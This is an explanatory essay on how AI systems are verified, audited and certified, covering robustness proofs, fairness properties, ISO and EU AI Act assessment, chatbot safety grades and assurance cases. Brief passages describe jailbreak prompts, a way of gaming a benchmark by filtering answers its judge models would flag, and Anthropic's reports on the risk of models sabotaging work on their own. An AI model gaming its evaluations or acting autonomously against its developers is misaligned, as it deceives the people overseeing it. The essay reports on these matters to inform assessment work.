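*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a way to get robustness certificates for networks of any size. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, has the network classify them, and takes the most common label. This vote acts as a "smoothed" classifier. An attacker's small change to the picture is much weaker than the noise, so it can shift the vote only slightly.

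Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the picture smaller than R can alter the smoothed classifier's label, where

R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change 100 of them by 16 brightness levels each without altering the label.

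The theorem requires no information about the inside of the network, but it requires pA and pB, which nobody can calculate exactly for a neural network. The certifier has to estimate them from a sample of noisy copies. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the label "person", the certifier can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least about 0.87. Using 0.87 for pA and 0.13 for pB in the formula reduces R to about 0.56. The certificate then holds with 99.9% confidence, so a certifier that issued 10,000 of them could expect up to ten to be wrong.

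Smoothing also requires the robot to classify many noisy copies of every camera frame, and the noise makes its classifications less accurate. In 2019, a smoothed classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was right 67% of the time and certifiably right at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the pictures. The basic method covers only changes of limited total size, but a small turn of the camera can change almost every pixel by a large amount. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that use other kinds of noise to cover regions of other shapes, as well as several negative results about smoothing.

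### A fairness property with a proof

Some fairness properties are precise enough to prove. Suppose the ranking system calculates a score f(x, a) from the applicant's sex, a, and everything else in the application, x. The vendor could try to prove that

f(x, a) = f(x, a′) for every x and every pair of values a and a′

This is like running the paired-CV test on every possible application. The verifier makes two copies of the network, gives them the same x but different values of a, and searches for a case where the scores differ. Until recently, the common format for stating verification problems couldn't express a comparison between two runs of one network. Ladner and colleagues report that a version released in 2026 can, and that NNV, one of the competing tools, now covers fairness.

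The vendor could also prove that an extra year of relevant experience never lowers an applicant's score, a kind of property called monotonicity. Rejected applicants would probably welcome this guarantee, but providing it isn't trivial. In a new set of 50 monotonicity problems, four tools found a counterexample for every aircraft network they checked.

The vendor can meet the first requirement without a verifier by deleting the field for sex, since a score can't depend on a number that the network never receives. But the requirement is weak, because other fields can act as proxies for sex. Suppose the system rejects everyone with a career gap of more than a year and selects everyone else. If 10% of men and 40% of women have such a gap, it selects 90% of the men and 60% of the women. The proof is still valid, but the result could be indirect discrimination under EU law.

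A stricter requirement could compare each woman with the man she would have been, changing her career gap, hobbies and first name along with her sex. A verifier could check this requirement too, but only after someone had specified how each of these traits depends on sex. Experts could disagree about whether she would have taken a shorter career break as a man, and a solver can't determine who is right.

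### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes making such assumptions explicit. Its approach requires a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings respond to its actions, and a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

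For the warehouse robot, the specification might be that the robot is never moving when it touches a person. The world model might state that people walk at up to 1.6 metres per second, that the robot travels at 1 metre per second, that it starts braking 0.2 seconds after it detects someone, and that it then slows by 2 metres per second every second. The robot needs 0.7 seconds to stop and covers 0.45 metres in that time, while the person covers up to 1.12 metres. Together they cover at most 1.57 metres, so if the robot detects everyone within 1.6 metres, it will always stop in time. But if somebody runs towards it at 4 metres per second, it needs to detect them from 3.25 metres away. The robot could therefore hit the runner while moving, even though the proof is correct.

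Small versions of this approach already work. Each problem in one set from the 2026 competition combines a controller, the physics of the machine it controls and a set of safety limits. The task is to determine whether the limits hold in every state within a given range. The winner settled all 12 problems, six with a proof and six with a counterexample, but each machine's state is only two to six numbers. In another set, about a flying drone, two tools settled all 80 problems. Kaulen and colleagues explain that a small neural network imitates the drone's motion in these problems, so the proofs apply to that network rather than to the drone itself.

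The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can write a world model for a system that operates in the open world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and the use. Where the facts are uncertain, the model should make cautious assumptions, such as that everyone in the warehouse might run. This is a good answer for the warehouse robot, whose maker can measure braking distances and slow the machine down. It is much less convincing for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because the harm depends on what millions of people believe and do afterwards. A cautious model would have to assume that some of them will misuse almost any answer, so no useful chatbot could pass.

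Sceptics can also object that large models are far too large for current verifiers. One reply is to verify a smaller component between the model and the world. A proposal accompanying the sentence problems is to use a verified network as a filter for a larger language system. A conventional laser scanner does a similar job for the robot. The large model then needs no proof, but such safeguards can enforce only rules that someone has managed to write down.

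### If AI writes the proofs

AI is making proofs easier to produce. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025) tests whether language models can write programs with machine-checked proofs that the programs meet formal specifications. It contains 12,504 specifications. Off-the-shelf models succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. On an older kind of Dafny task, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures are from September 2025, and current models probably do better. AI can also write the verifiers. Two researchers used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, where it settled 3,108 problems and the organisers recorded no wrong results for it.

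Better provers won't remove every obstacle. Reluplex's complexity result applies to any verifier, including one written by AI, and some true claims about networks probably have no short proof. But engineers can often avoid the worst cases by training networks that are easier to verify, and AI can help with that too.

Writing specifications is the harder problem, and Bursuc's models were given theirs. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a prover would confirm that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. AI can help to find such loopholes, perhaps by generating absurd programs that satisfy a draft specification, so that people notice what they left out.

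Everyone recognises the right specification for sorting once they see it, but fairness has several competing metrics. An AI system could prove which of these metrics the ranking system satisfies, but not which one the employer should use. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the disagreement about AI systems will probably be about which specifications they should meet.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

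The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks already covers part of this subject. The first part, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of how to assess robustness. The second part, a 23-page international standard, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties (ISO/IEC, 2023).

The series has a broader goal than any current proof can achieve. *ISO/IEC NP 24029-2*, a project notice from BSI, Britain's standards body, describes robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its performance "under any conditions". A proof covers only the conditions written into it. The second part of the series is a methodology, so a robot maker that follows it still needs to know which images to test, which changes to allow and how large δ should be.

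A standard for warehouse robots could supply those numbers. It might require the vision system to recognise a person even if the camera moves by up to two millimetres. That is 200 times the hundredth of a millimetre used in the competition's camera problems. If no verifier can prove that a system meets this requirement, the committee could lower the limit until one can, or keep it and accept test results instead.

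## How are AI systems certified, and what does a certificate cover?

Someone has to review the evidence, whether it is a proof or a test result, and sign a verdict. An independent certifier can certify that the ranking system vendor's organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. The EU AI Act also requires an assessment of the ranking system itself, which the vendor can carry out alone.

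### Certifying the organisation

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025).

The vendor first proposes a scope, meaning the offices, activities and AI systems that its management system covers. It might choose "development and support of recruitment software" and leave out a chatbot it also sells. The certifier then calculates how many days the audit needs, starting from the number of people who work on AI and adjusting for other factors. It also assembles a team whose members together know the relevant kind of AI and the client's business.

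The initial audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors read documents such as the AI policy and the risk assessment, and check that the vendor is ready for a full audit. In the second, they look for evidence that staff follow those documents. Suppose the vendor's procedure requires an impact assessment before each release, and the vendor made 40 releases last year. The auditors might pick eight releases, ask for their assessments and interview the engineers. If two of the 40 releases had no assessment, a random sample of eight would miss both about 64% of the time.

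A single missing assessment would probably be a minor nonconformity, and the vendor could get its certificate by presenting a credible plan to fix it. If all eight were missing, the auditors would record a major nonconformity, and the certifier would have to confirm the correction before issuing a certificate. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final certification decision.

The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return for smaller surveillance audits in the first and second years, and do a full renewal audit before the certificate expires. They can also visit after a complaint or a major change. The certifier can suspend, withdraw or narrow the certificate.

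### What the organisation's certificate leaves out

No auditor ran the ranking system in this example. Auditors would normally find that the vendor conformed if it had followed its own procedure for measuring bias, whatever the result. The certificate also stays the same when the vendor releases a new model. It supports a claim about the model only indirectly, to the extent that a well-run company is more likely to notice and fix a bad one.

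*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) proposes a way to get more information from such an audit. It splits the standard's requirements into 159 questions. For each question, it records whether the organisation conforms, scores how mature the practice is, for instance in monitoring and improvement, and notes which part of the AI system the practice concerns.

The researchers tried this on the records of an invented robot company, Meridian Robotics. The company conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, but only 49 of those 143 answers (34%) reached the "High" band for assurance. Other reasonable cut-offs for that band put the share between 22% and 46%. These percentages are not evidence about real companies, because the researchers wrote Meridian's records and chose the cut-off.

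Meridian didn't monitor its models' performance in service, and it had left the network that carries stop commands to its robots outside the scope of its management system. Ordinary audit questions revealed some serious problems, with seven major nonconformities that Meridian would have had to correct before it could be certified. An audit of an organisation can therefore reveal gaps that matter for safety, although it can't establish that the robots stop in time.

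Surve and colleagues also applied their questions to an accident in October 2023, when another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi stopped, but then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. The public record contained enough evidence to answer 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of the answers were nonconformities.

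The problems fell into four areas: the company's governance and communication, the car's perception of the pedestrian, its decision to move, and the remote staff's ability to step in. This breakdown is useful for repairs because different people would have to fix a failure to disclose information and a failure of post-collision control. An ordinary audit report could list both simply as major nonconformities.

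The exercise doesn't show that an audit would have prevented the accident. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, too late for Cruise to have held a certificate. Accident reports focus on what failed and seldom describe routines that worked, which makes a result like 50 out of 51 almost inevitable. Surve and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that they used the same public sources to answer the questions and to interpret the answers.

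An auditor who visited a month before the accident would have seen a different file. It might well have listed pulling over after a collision as a safety feature, and to object, the auditor would have had to think of a case where a person was trapped under the car. A fairer test would give assessors only records from before an accident, mixed with records from companies that had no accident, and check whether the assessors could tell which were which.

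### Assessing the product under the AI Act

The AI Act has two main procedures for assessing high-risk systems. In one, called "internal control", the provider assesses its own system. In the other, a notified body (an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products) assesses it. The procedure depends on the type of system.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider |
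| Biometrics, including face recognition and emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI covered by certain EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, with the AI Act's requirements added |

So the vendor of the ranking system assesses itself. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, that its technical documentation shows compliance with requirements such as those on risk, data and accuracy, and that it developed and monitors the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. The vendor has no certificate to show buyers, because this process produces only a declaration.

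In October 2026, EN 18286 is still the only cited standard, and it covers the provider's organisation rather than its product. If the rules applied today, a provider of face recognition would need a notified body because no cited standard covers its product. No cited standard covers the hiring vendor's product either, but the vendor could still assess itself against requirements that use words like "appropriate".

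Some product laws let makers of AI systems skip outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council now allow this only if the makers also follow standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system, a condition similar to the one for biometrics. Under the same amendment, a system that falls under both a product law and a use the Act lists as high-risk is assessed under the product law's procedure.

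A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and it gets access to the training, validation and test data. It can demand further tests, or run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can also inspect the trained model and its parameters, but only after exhausting other reasonable ways of checking. Its certificates last up to four years for a listed use and up to five for a regulated product, after which the provider can apply for renewal.

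This certificate concerns a particular system, so it comes much closer to what a buyer probably has in mind, but it still depends on what the assessor counts as enough. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act into activities an assessor could carry out and sorts them into controls and tests. Eight of the nine risk-management activities are controls. Five of the seven activities for robustness and safety are tests, but several of these involve checking whether someone has done the testing, such as stress tests or simulated attacks, without specifying an acceptable result.

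Their case study shows how broadly a general requirement can be interpreted. It concerns a system that the truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. The entry under fairness in data is that the developers balanced the attack data so that detection performance would be representative. That is sensible engineering, but a reader who saw only a tick beside "fairness" would probably think it meant something else.

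### What happened when people tried it

The published trials of product assessment are small. The most detailed ones concern RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam records the viewer's face and the plot of a film changes with the emotion that the software detects. In *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried to certify this software, a publicly available program called EmoPy. They used a guide from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, the AI Assessment Catalogue, in which assessors complete a long questionnaire on six aspects of an AI system.

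Autischer and colleagues examined EmoPy's reliability and fairness. Its reliability could be certified if somebody improved the testing and documentation. Its fairness could not be certified because the documents didn't define which groups to compare or how, so the assessors calculated no fairness metrics. EmoPy no longer had active developers who could fill the gaps. The assessors also found the catalogue slow to use, with some questions that nearly repeated one another.

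They then rebuilt the software so that they could repair it, as Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, describe. The rebuilt baseline chose correctly among four emotions 54% of the time. Testing revealed something that the accuracy figures had hidden, which was that the model's average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, when spreading its confidence evenly over the four emotions would give 25%. (This may partly be a side effect of the training method, which didn't reward the model for producing meaningful probabilities.)

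They enlarged the network, added images and labelled the faces by sex, race and age. They then assessed it again, and it passed on both reliability and fairness. The table gives the main results.

| Measure | Result | Stated limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68.19% | At least 60% | Met |
| Gap in accuracy between women and men | 3.56 points | None | Acceptable |
| Largest gap between racial groups | 7.85 points | None | Acceptable |
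| Accuracy on blurred images | 54.89% | None | Acceptable, since the operator can prevent blur |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | 45.61% | None | Set aside as a known limitation |

The only numerical limit is 60%, and Autischer and colleagues don't derive it from a law or a standard. If they had applied it to each age group, the system would have failed. They set the result for older people aside because they could find no more training images and because older people were not the installation's main audience. They add that the problem would have to be solved before the system was used for other purposes. Their decision is reasonable for an art installation, but it means "fair" on the certificate would depend on a judgement about who is likely to visit.

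They also counted a rise in average confidence from 27% to 79% as an improvement. If that average covers the same test images as the accuracy figure, the new model is overconfident, since it is right only 68% of the time. Another assessor, who wanted confidence to match accuracy, could have judged the change a flaw. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise would not satisfy the AI Act. The catalogue isn't a harmonised standard, and emotion recognition is among the biometric systems that would currently need assessment by a notified body.

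*AI Assessment in Practice*, presented at a 2024 symposium on scaling up AI assessment, describes a scheme that Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed with the Swiss certifier CertX. They drew on 38 laws, standards and guidance documents to write 139 objectives with 260 "means of compliance". They also evaluated 95 technical methods for checking models and tried out their tools on two image-recognition systems, one for skin lesions and one for vehicles on construction sites.

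Under one objective, the applicant defines the performance metrics, justifies its choice and states the performance it expects. It is proposing its own pass mark, though in this case a certifier reads its reasons. Reliability has 105 means of compliance and safety has six, but these counts are a poor guide to importance because Forster and colleagues began with reliability and transparency, which were easier to automate. They left fairness for a later version and note that it has no universally accepted metrics. The two trials show that the tools run on real systems, but not whether certified systems cause fewer problems, which is much harder to study.

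### Who chooses and pays the assessor?

The company being assessed normally pays the outside assessor's fee. ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to limit this conflict of interest. Under the final draft, certifiers may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". They may teach public courses that contain only general information, and may point out room for improvement without recommending a particular solution. They must also have insurance or something equivalent to cover damage from failures in their certification work.

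These rules stop a certifier from auditing its own advice, but the client still chooses the certifier and can pick a more lenient one next time. Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that this matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. Other auditors were assigned at random, were paid from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. They reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. Lenient AI assessors would presumably be harder to catch, because a verdict that a model is "appropriately" accurate is harder to recheck than a pollution reading.

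Under the amended AI Act, providers of a small group of systems still pay their outside assessor directly but no longer choose it. If a company builds, say, an emotion recognition product on its own general-purpose model and the product needs outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the job if it does the work badly.

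An auditor's independence is of little use without access to the system. The first team to assess EmoPy was independent of its developers but worked from documents, and it discovered the low confidence only once it had a version it could run. Auditors who see only the vendor's documentation will often miss whatever the vendor didn't think to measure.

### When a verdict goes out of date

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change to a system already on the market that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

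For example, the vendor might retrain the ranking system every month on new applications. It would need no new assessment if it stayed within the limits set out in its first one. Replacing the scoring model with a language model, a change not foreseen in that assessment, would require a new one if it affected compliance, and the vendor could hardly determine that without retesting much of the system. Under internal control, the vendor itself decides whether a change affects compliance, and vague requirements make this harder. When a standard says that accuracy must be "appropriate", it is unclear whether a fall from 90% to 87% affects compliance.

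A customer can also change the system's purpose. If an employer began using the rankings to decide whom to dismiss, it could become the provider under the law and have to arrange an assessment. The European Parliament and Council now specify what the original vendor must then do, including disclosing known limitations and giving the new provider technical access for testing.

The definition doesn't cover changes in the world around an unmodified system. Suppose a large local factory closes and hundreds of its workers apply for warehouse jobs, with CVs unlike any in the training data. The ranking system may treat them badly, but nobody has modified it, so nothing triggers a new assessment. The vendor must still monitor the system after sale and correct it if it no longer complies. Buscemi and colleagues go further, listing shifts in the data, new settings and model updates as reasons for a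 provider to reassess its system.

Automation can make reassessment cheaper. Forster and colleagues built software that reruns its tests whenever somebody changes the model's code or the data set. This would catch many faulty updates, but the tests wouldn't cover the factory workers until somebody added their applications to the test data.

### Draft standards for assessment

Standards bodies are also working on how to carry out assessments. CEN and CENELEC first reviewed existing methods and tools in *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) and are now drafting prEN 18285. StandICT.eu's *AI Conformity assessment framework (prEN 18285)* describes the draft as mainly for organisations that develop and run certification schemes. The project page from Germany's standards body, DIN's *prEN 18285*, gives a scope addressed mainly to providers of high-risk systems, covering both internal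 control and assessment by a notified body. That version would be more useful to the hiring vendor, which has to do its own assessment.

ISO/IEC 42007 will provide a framework for designing certification schemes for AI systems. It had reached the committee draft stage by February 2026, according to ETUC's newsletter, where the number appears as 42107. National bodies also had until 29 April to vote on whether to start ISO/IEC 26582, on assessing an AI system's "functional correctness", which roughly means how accurate its results are.

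Of the three, ISO/IEC 26582 would come closest to covering a property of the system itself. It could help two laboratories reach the same error rate for a program that reads printed invoices, because anyone can look up the right answer. To measure the ranking system's error rate, the laboratories would first have to agree on which applicants deserved an interview.

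## What can replace a simple pass or fail?

Two laboratories that agree on an error rate can publish the rate itself instead of a pass or fail. Fairness and safety come in degrees, so buyers may learn more from a verdict that keeps some of the detail. The table lists five options.

| Verdict | What the reader gets | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Limit with stated uncertainty | A measured value, its margin of error and a pass or fail | Whoever writes the limit |
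| Grade | A place on a scale | Whoever draws up the scale, then the buyer |
| Assurance case | An argument and its evidence | Whoever reviews the argument |
| Disclosure | Several metrics and no verdict | The reader |
| Continuous monitoring | A running record and conditions for withdrawal | Whoever sets the conditions |

### A limit with stated uncertainty

The smallest change is to keep the pass or fail but attach it to a fully specified measurement. For the ranking system, a clause might read:

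> Among applicants for warehouse jobs through the system in the 12 months before the test, the share of women selected for interview, divided by the share of men selected, shall be at least 0.80 at the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. The tester shall run the released version of the system on these applications with the employer's cut-off, and shall include at least 1,000 women and 1,000 men. The tester shall leave out applicants who did not state their sex, who shall make up no more than 1% of the total. The result expires after 12 months, or earlier if the provider changes the model or the employer changes the cut-off.

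Suppose 2,000 men, 2,000 women and 40 people who don't state their sex apply. The system selects 600 of the men (30%) and 540 of the women (27%). The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90, with an interval of about 0.82 to 0.99, so the system passes. A second auditor with the same records should reach the same verdict.

The vendor has now complied with the clause. But suppose 1,000 of those women and 600 of those men could do the job, and the system selected 500 of the qualified women and 480 of the qualified men. A qualified man then had an 80% chance of an interview, and a qualified woman only 50%. The clause doesn't limit that difference, and it doesn't cover ethnic origin, age, disability or office jobs. Full compliance shows one exact fact about selection rates, but it doesn't show that the system is fair in general.

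Small choices in how a standard is written can also decide whether a system passes. If the system selected 12 of the 40 people who didn't state their sex, and all 12 were men while the other 28 were women, the lower end of the interval would drop to 0.79. A stricter committee could require the tester to assume this worst case, and the system would then fail.

A vendor with ten customers could get around the clause by running the test on each customer's applicants and submitting only the best result. If the true ratio is exactly 0.80 everywhere, each test has about a 2.5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 22%. The clause should also require the vendor to submit the results of every test it ran. Statisticians understand well how such intervals behave, but there is much less evidence on whether applicants fare better when a vendor has to meet such a limit.

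### Grades

MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chatbots with a benchmark called AILuminate. The tester sends the chatbot prompts that might lead to a harmful answer, such as a request for help with a violent crime, and other AI models judge which answers break the benchmark's rules. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced version 1.0, defines the score S as the percentage of answers that break the rules. Dividing S by the score of a reference system gives a ratio, S*.

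| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S is at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | S* is at most 0.5 |
| Good | S* is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S* is at least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | S* is 3 or more |

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that people can download relatively freely, and using the worse of their two scores. "Good" therefore means roughly as safe as the best small open models. A chatbot that scores 3% is Good if the reference scores 4%, but it drops to Fair, without having changed, if a later reference scores 2%. This is a sensible way to raise expectations over time, but readers can learn little from a grade unless they know its date.

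The bands can also be wider than their names suggest. A draft MLCommons benchmark tests models with "jailbreaks", prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules. On the charts in *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the "Good" band covers models that break the rules in 7.7% to 23.1% of their answers. Few buyers would guess that a "Good" chatbot might break the rules more than a fifth of the time, even when prompts are written to provoke it.

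No chatbot in that test or in version 1.0 of the safety benchmark earned an Excellent. A chatbot with that grade could still give up to 1,000 harmful answers to a million such prompts. The grade covers only 12 kinds of hazard, in single exchanges with users who have at most moderate knowledge of how to misuse a chatbot. It doesn't cover inaccurate medical advice or bias, so a model that earned it could still write biased summaries of CVs. MLCommons warns in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that its tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal a weakness but can't show that a model is safe.

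MLCommons lists version 1.0 of the safety benchmark, with 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 secret test prompts per language, and a draft version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark. *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (insideHPC, 2025) reported that the French edition of the safety benchmark came out in February 2025 as version 1.1. MLCommons planned a full version of the jailbreak benchmark for early 2026, and cautioned that the draft's error rates were not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. In the draft's results, 35 of the 39 systems got a lower grade under attack than for ordinary safety.

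The models that judge the answers cause the largest known error. MLCommons tuned them to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so they also flag many harmless ones. *AILuminate* points out that the reference score has the same bias, which reduces the effect on grades, but the bias doesn't cancel out completely. Suppose the judges catch every harmful answer and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. A chatbot with 1% harmful answers then scores about 6%, and a reference with 4% scores about 9%. The measured ratio is 0.68 when the true ratio is 0.25, so the chatbot gets a Good instead of a Very Good. A flawless chatbot would score 5% and could never be Excellent. *AILuminate* acknowledges that the margin of error can span several grades.

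*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer who obtained the judging models could filter out every answer they would flag and get a perfect score. MLCommons therefore keeps its method of combining the judges secret. Companies can also avoid a bad grade by keeping their systems out of the published results. xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA each had a system that qualified, but they prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit it.

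McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks on how well they guard against 57 ways of misleading their users. AILuminate had the highest average, 74 out of 100, but it scored only 51 for how fully it covers its subject. Some of the researchers also worked on AILuminate. The scores reflect its precautions against misleading users, but they don't show whether chatbots with better AILuminate grades do less harm, which is what a buyer would most like to know.

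### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A small part of one for the warehouse robot might look like this:

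| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The risk that the robot injures someone in the aisles of this warehouse is acceptably low |
| Argument | A laser scanner that works independently of the AI detects anyone in an aisle and stops the robot before it reaches them |
| Evidence | The scanner's certificate, braking tests on this floor and a survey of the aisles for blind spots |

A reviewer could accept all the evidence and still reject the argument. For instance, if the scanner scans only at ankle height, it may miss somebody leaning into the aisle from a ladder. An auditor with a list of controls would have ticked the scanner, the tests and the survey. The argument, in the middle row, is easy to neglect. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test evidence, with no argument for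 why that evidence is enough.

A claim can also be comparative. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes arguments that a system is no worse than some baseline. The vendor of the ranking system might argue that it is no more biased than the recruiters who used to read the CVs. This is easier to support than a claim that the system is unbiased, but it is less reassuring if the recruiters were badly biased.

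Anthropic has published the best-known recent examples for advanced AI. In 2025 it argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. A LessWrong post, *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called this the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, saw unredacted drafts and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) did the same for a report on Claude Opus 4.6.

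Outside review can find faults that a pass or fail would hide. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 included a section on AI that automates AI research. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers objected that the argument did not consider that AI could speed up this research substantially before automating it fully. They also doubted some of the survey evidence, because they had found it hard to get calibrated answers to similar surveys in their own research.

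But the developer chooses which claims to argue. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), hacking was the biggest reason for changes in Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, but had no chapter or formal rating because it isn't one of the four threats in the company's policy. The rating for automated research stayed "low", although the models now did so well on the company's best tests that the scores provided little information. The blogger thezvi adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust entitled to request an outside review of the report had not requested one.

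### The Nimrod inquiry

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes this confirmation bias as one of safety researcher Nancy Leveson's main objections to safety cases.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and recounts the accident in Haddon-Cave (2013), *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*. The aircraft had a safety case, which he called a "lamentable job from start to finish". The people who worked on the safety case assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to the extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230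 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

The safety case listed the fatal hazard. But the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire risk from that pipe, according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Confirmation bias may explain why nobody worried about the gaps, but rushed work and poor management also contributed.

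Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that Haddon-Cave wanted organisations to write safety cases in-house, keep them focused and proportionate, and call them "risk cases". The new name would remind writers to look for danger. Britain's defence ministry later considered and rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues, who would prefer developers to begin the safety case during design, keep a log of hazards, and update both until the system goes out of service. They compare this to aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with successful test flights only part of the evidence. A company that starts its safety case once the model is ready to sell has a strong reason to conclude that the model is safe.

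These remedies probably help, but they may not be enough. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research that found it "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Putting a number on one's confidence in the argument isn't a reliable fix either, because *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method gives trustworthy results in practice. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take the risk of confirmation bias seriously, but point out that for most safety activities nobody has established whether they work or justify their cost. The Nimrod inquiry shows what a bad safety case can miss, but we can't tell from one accident how many others good safety cases have prevented.

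### Disclosure without a limit

A standard could also require the vendor to publish its results in a fixed format, without setting a limit on them. For the ranking system, the vendor might report the selection rate, error rates and precision for each group, along with the designs it rejected. In the earlier example with groups A and B, equalising the false positive rates would have meant interviewing 120 more people, all of them unqualified and from group B. An employer who knew this could decide whether the change was worth making.

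Disclosure suits fairness because it doesn't require the committee to pick one definition. Bisconti and Galisai also suggest that providers publish a statement of which functions they have tested, which they haven't, and when they plan to test the rest. This would make it harder to pass off a narrow test as a broad one.

A fixed format stops the vendor from reporting only the metrics that make it look good, but the vendor could still choose a favourable set of applicants, or publish nothing and hope nobody checks. New York's experience with published bias audits suggests that disclosure needs an active enforcer. Rejected applicants also can't switch to different software when they dislike the results, so they benefit mainly if an employer, regulator, court or journalist acts on what the vendor has published.

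### Monitoring with a trigger for withdrawal

Bisconti and Galisai want providers to define in advance what they will monitor, which results warrant an investigation and which require corrective action. The strongest corrective action is to withdraw the system. For the ranking system, the hard part is deciding which results should lead to withdrawal.

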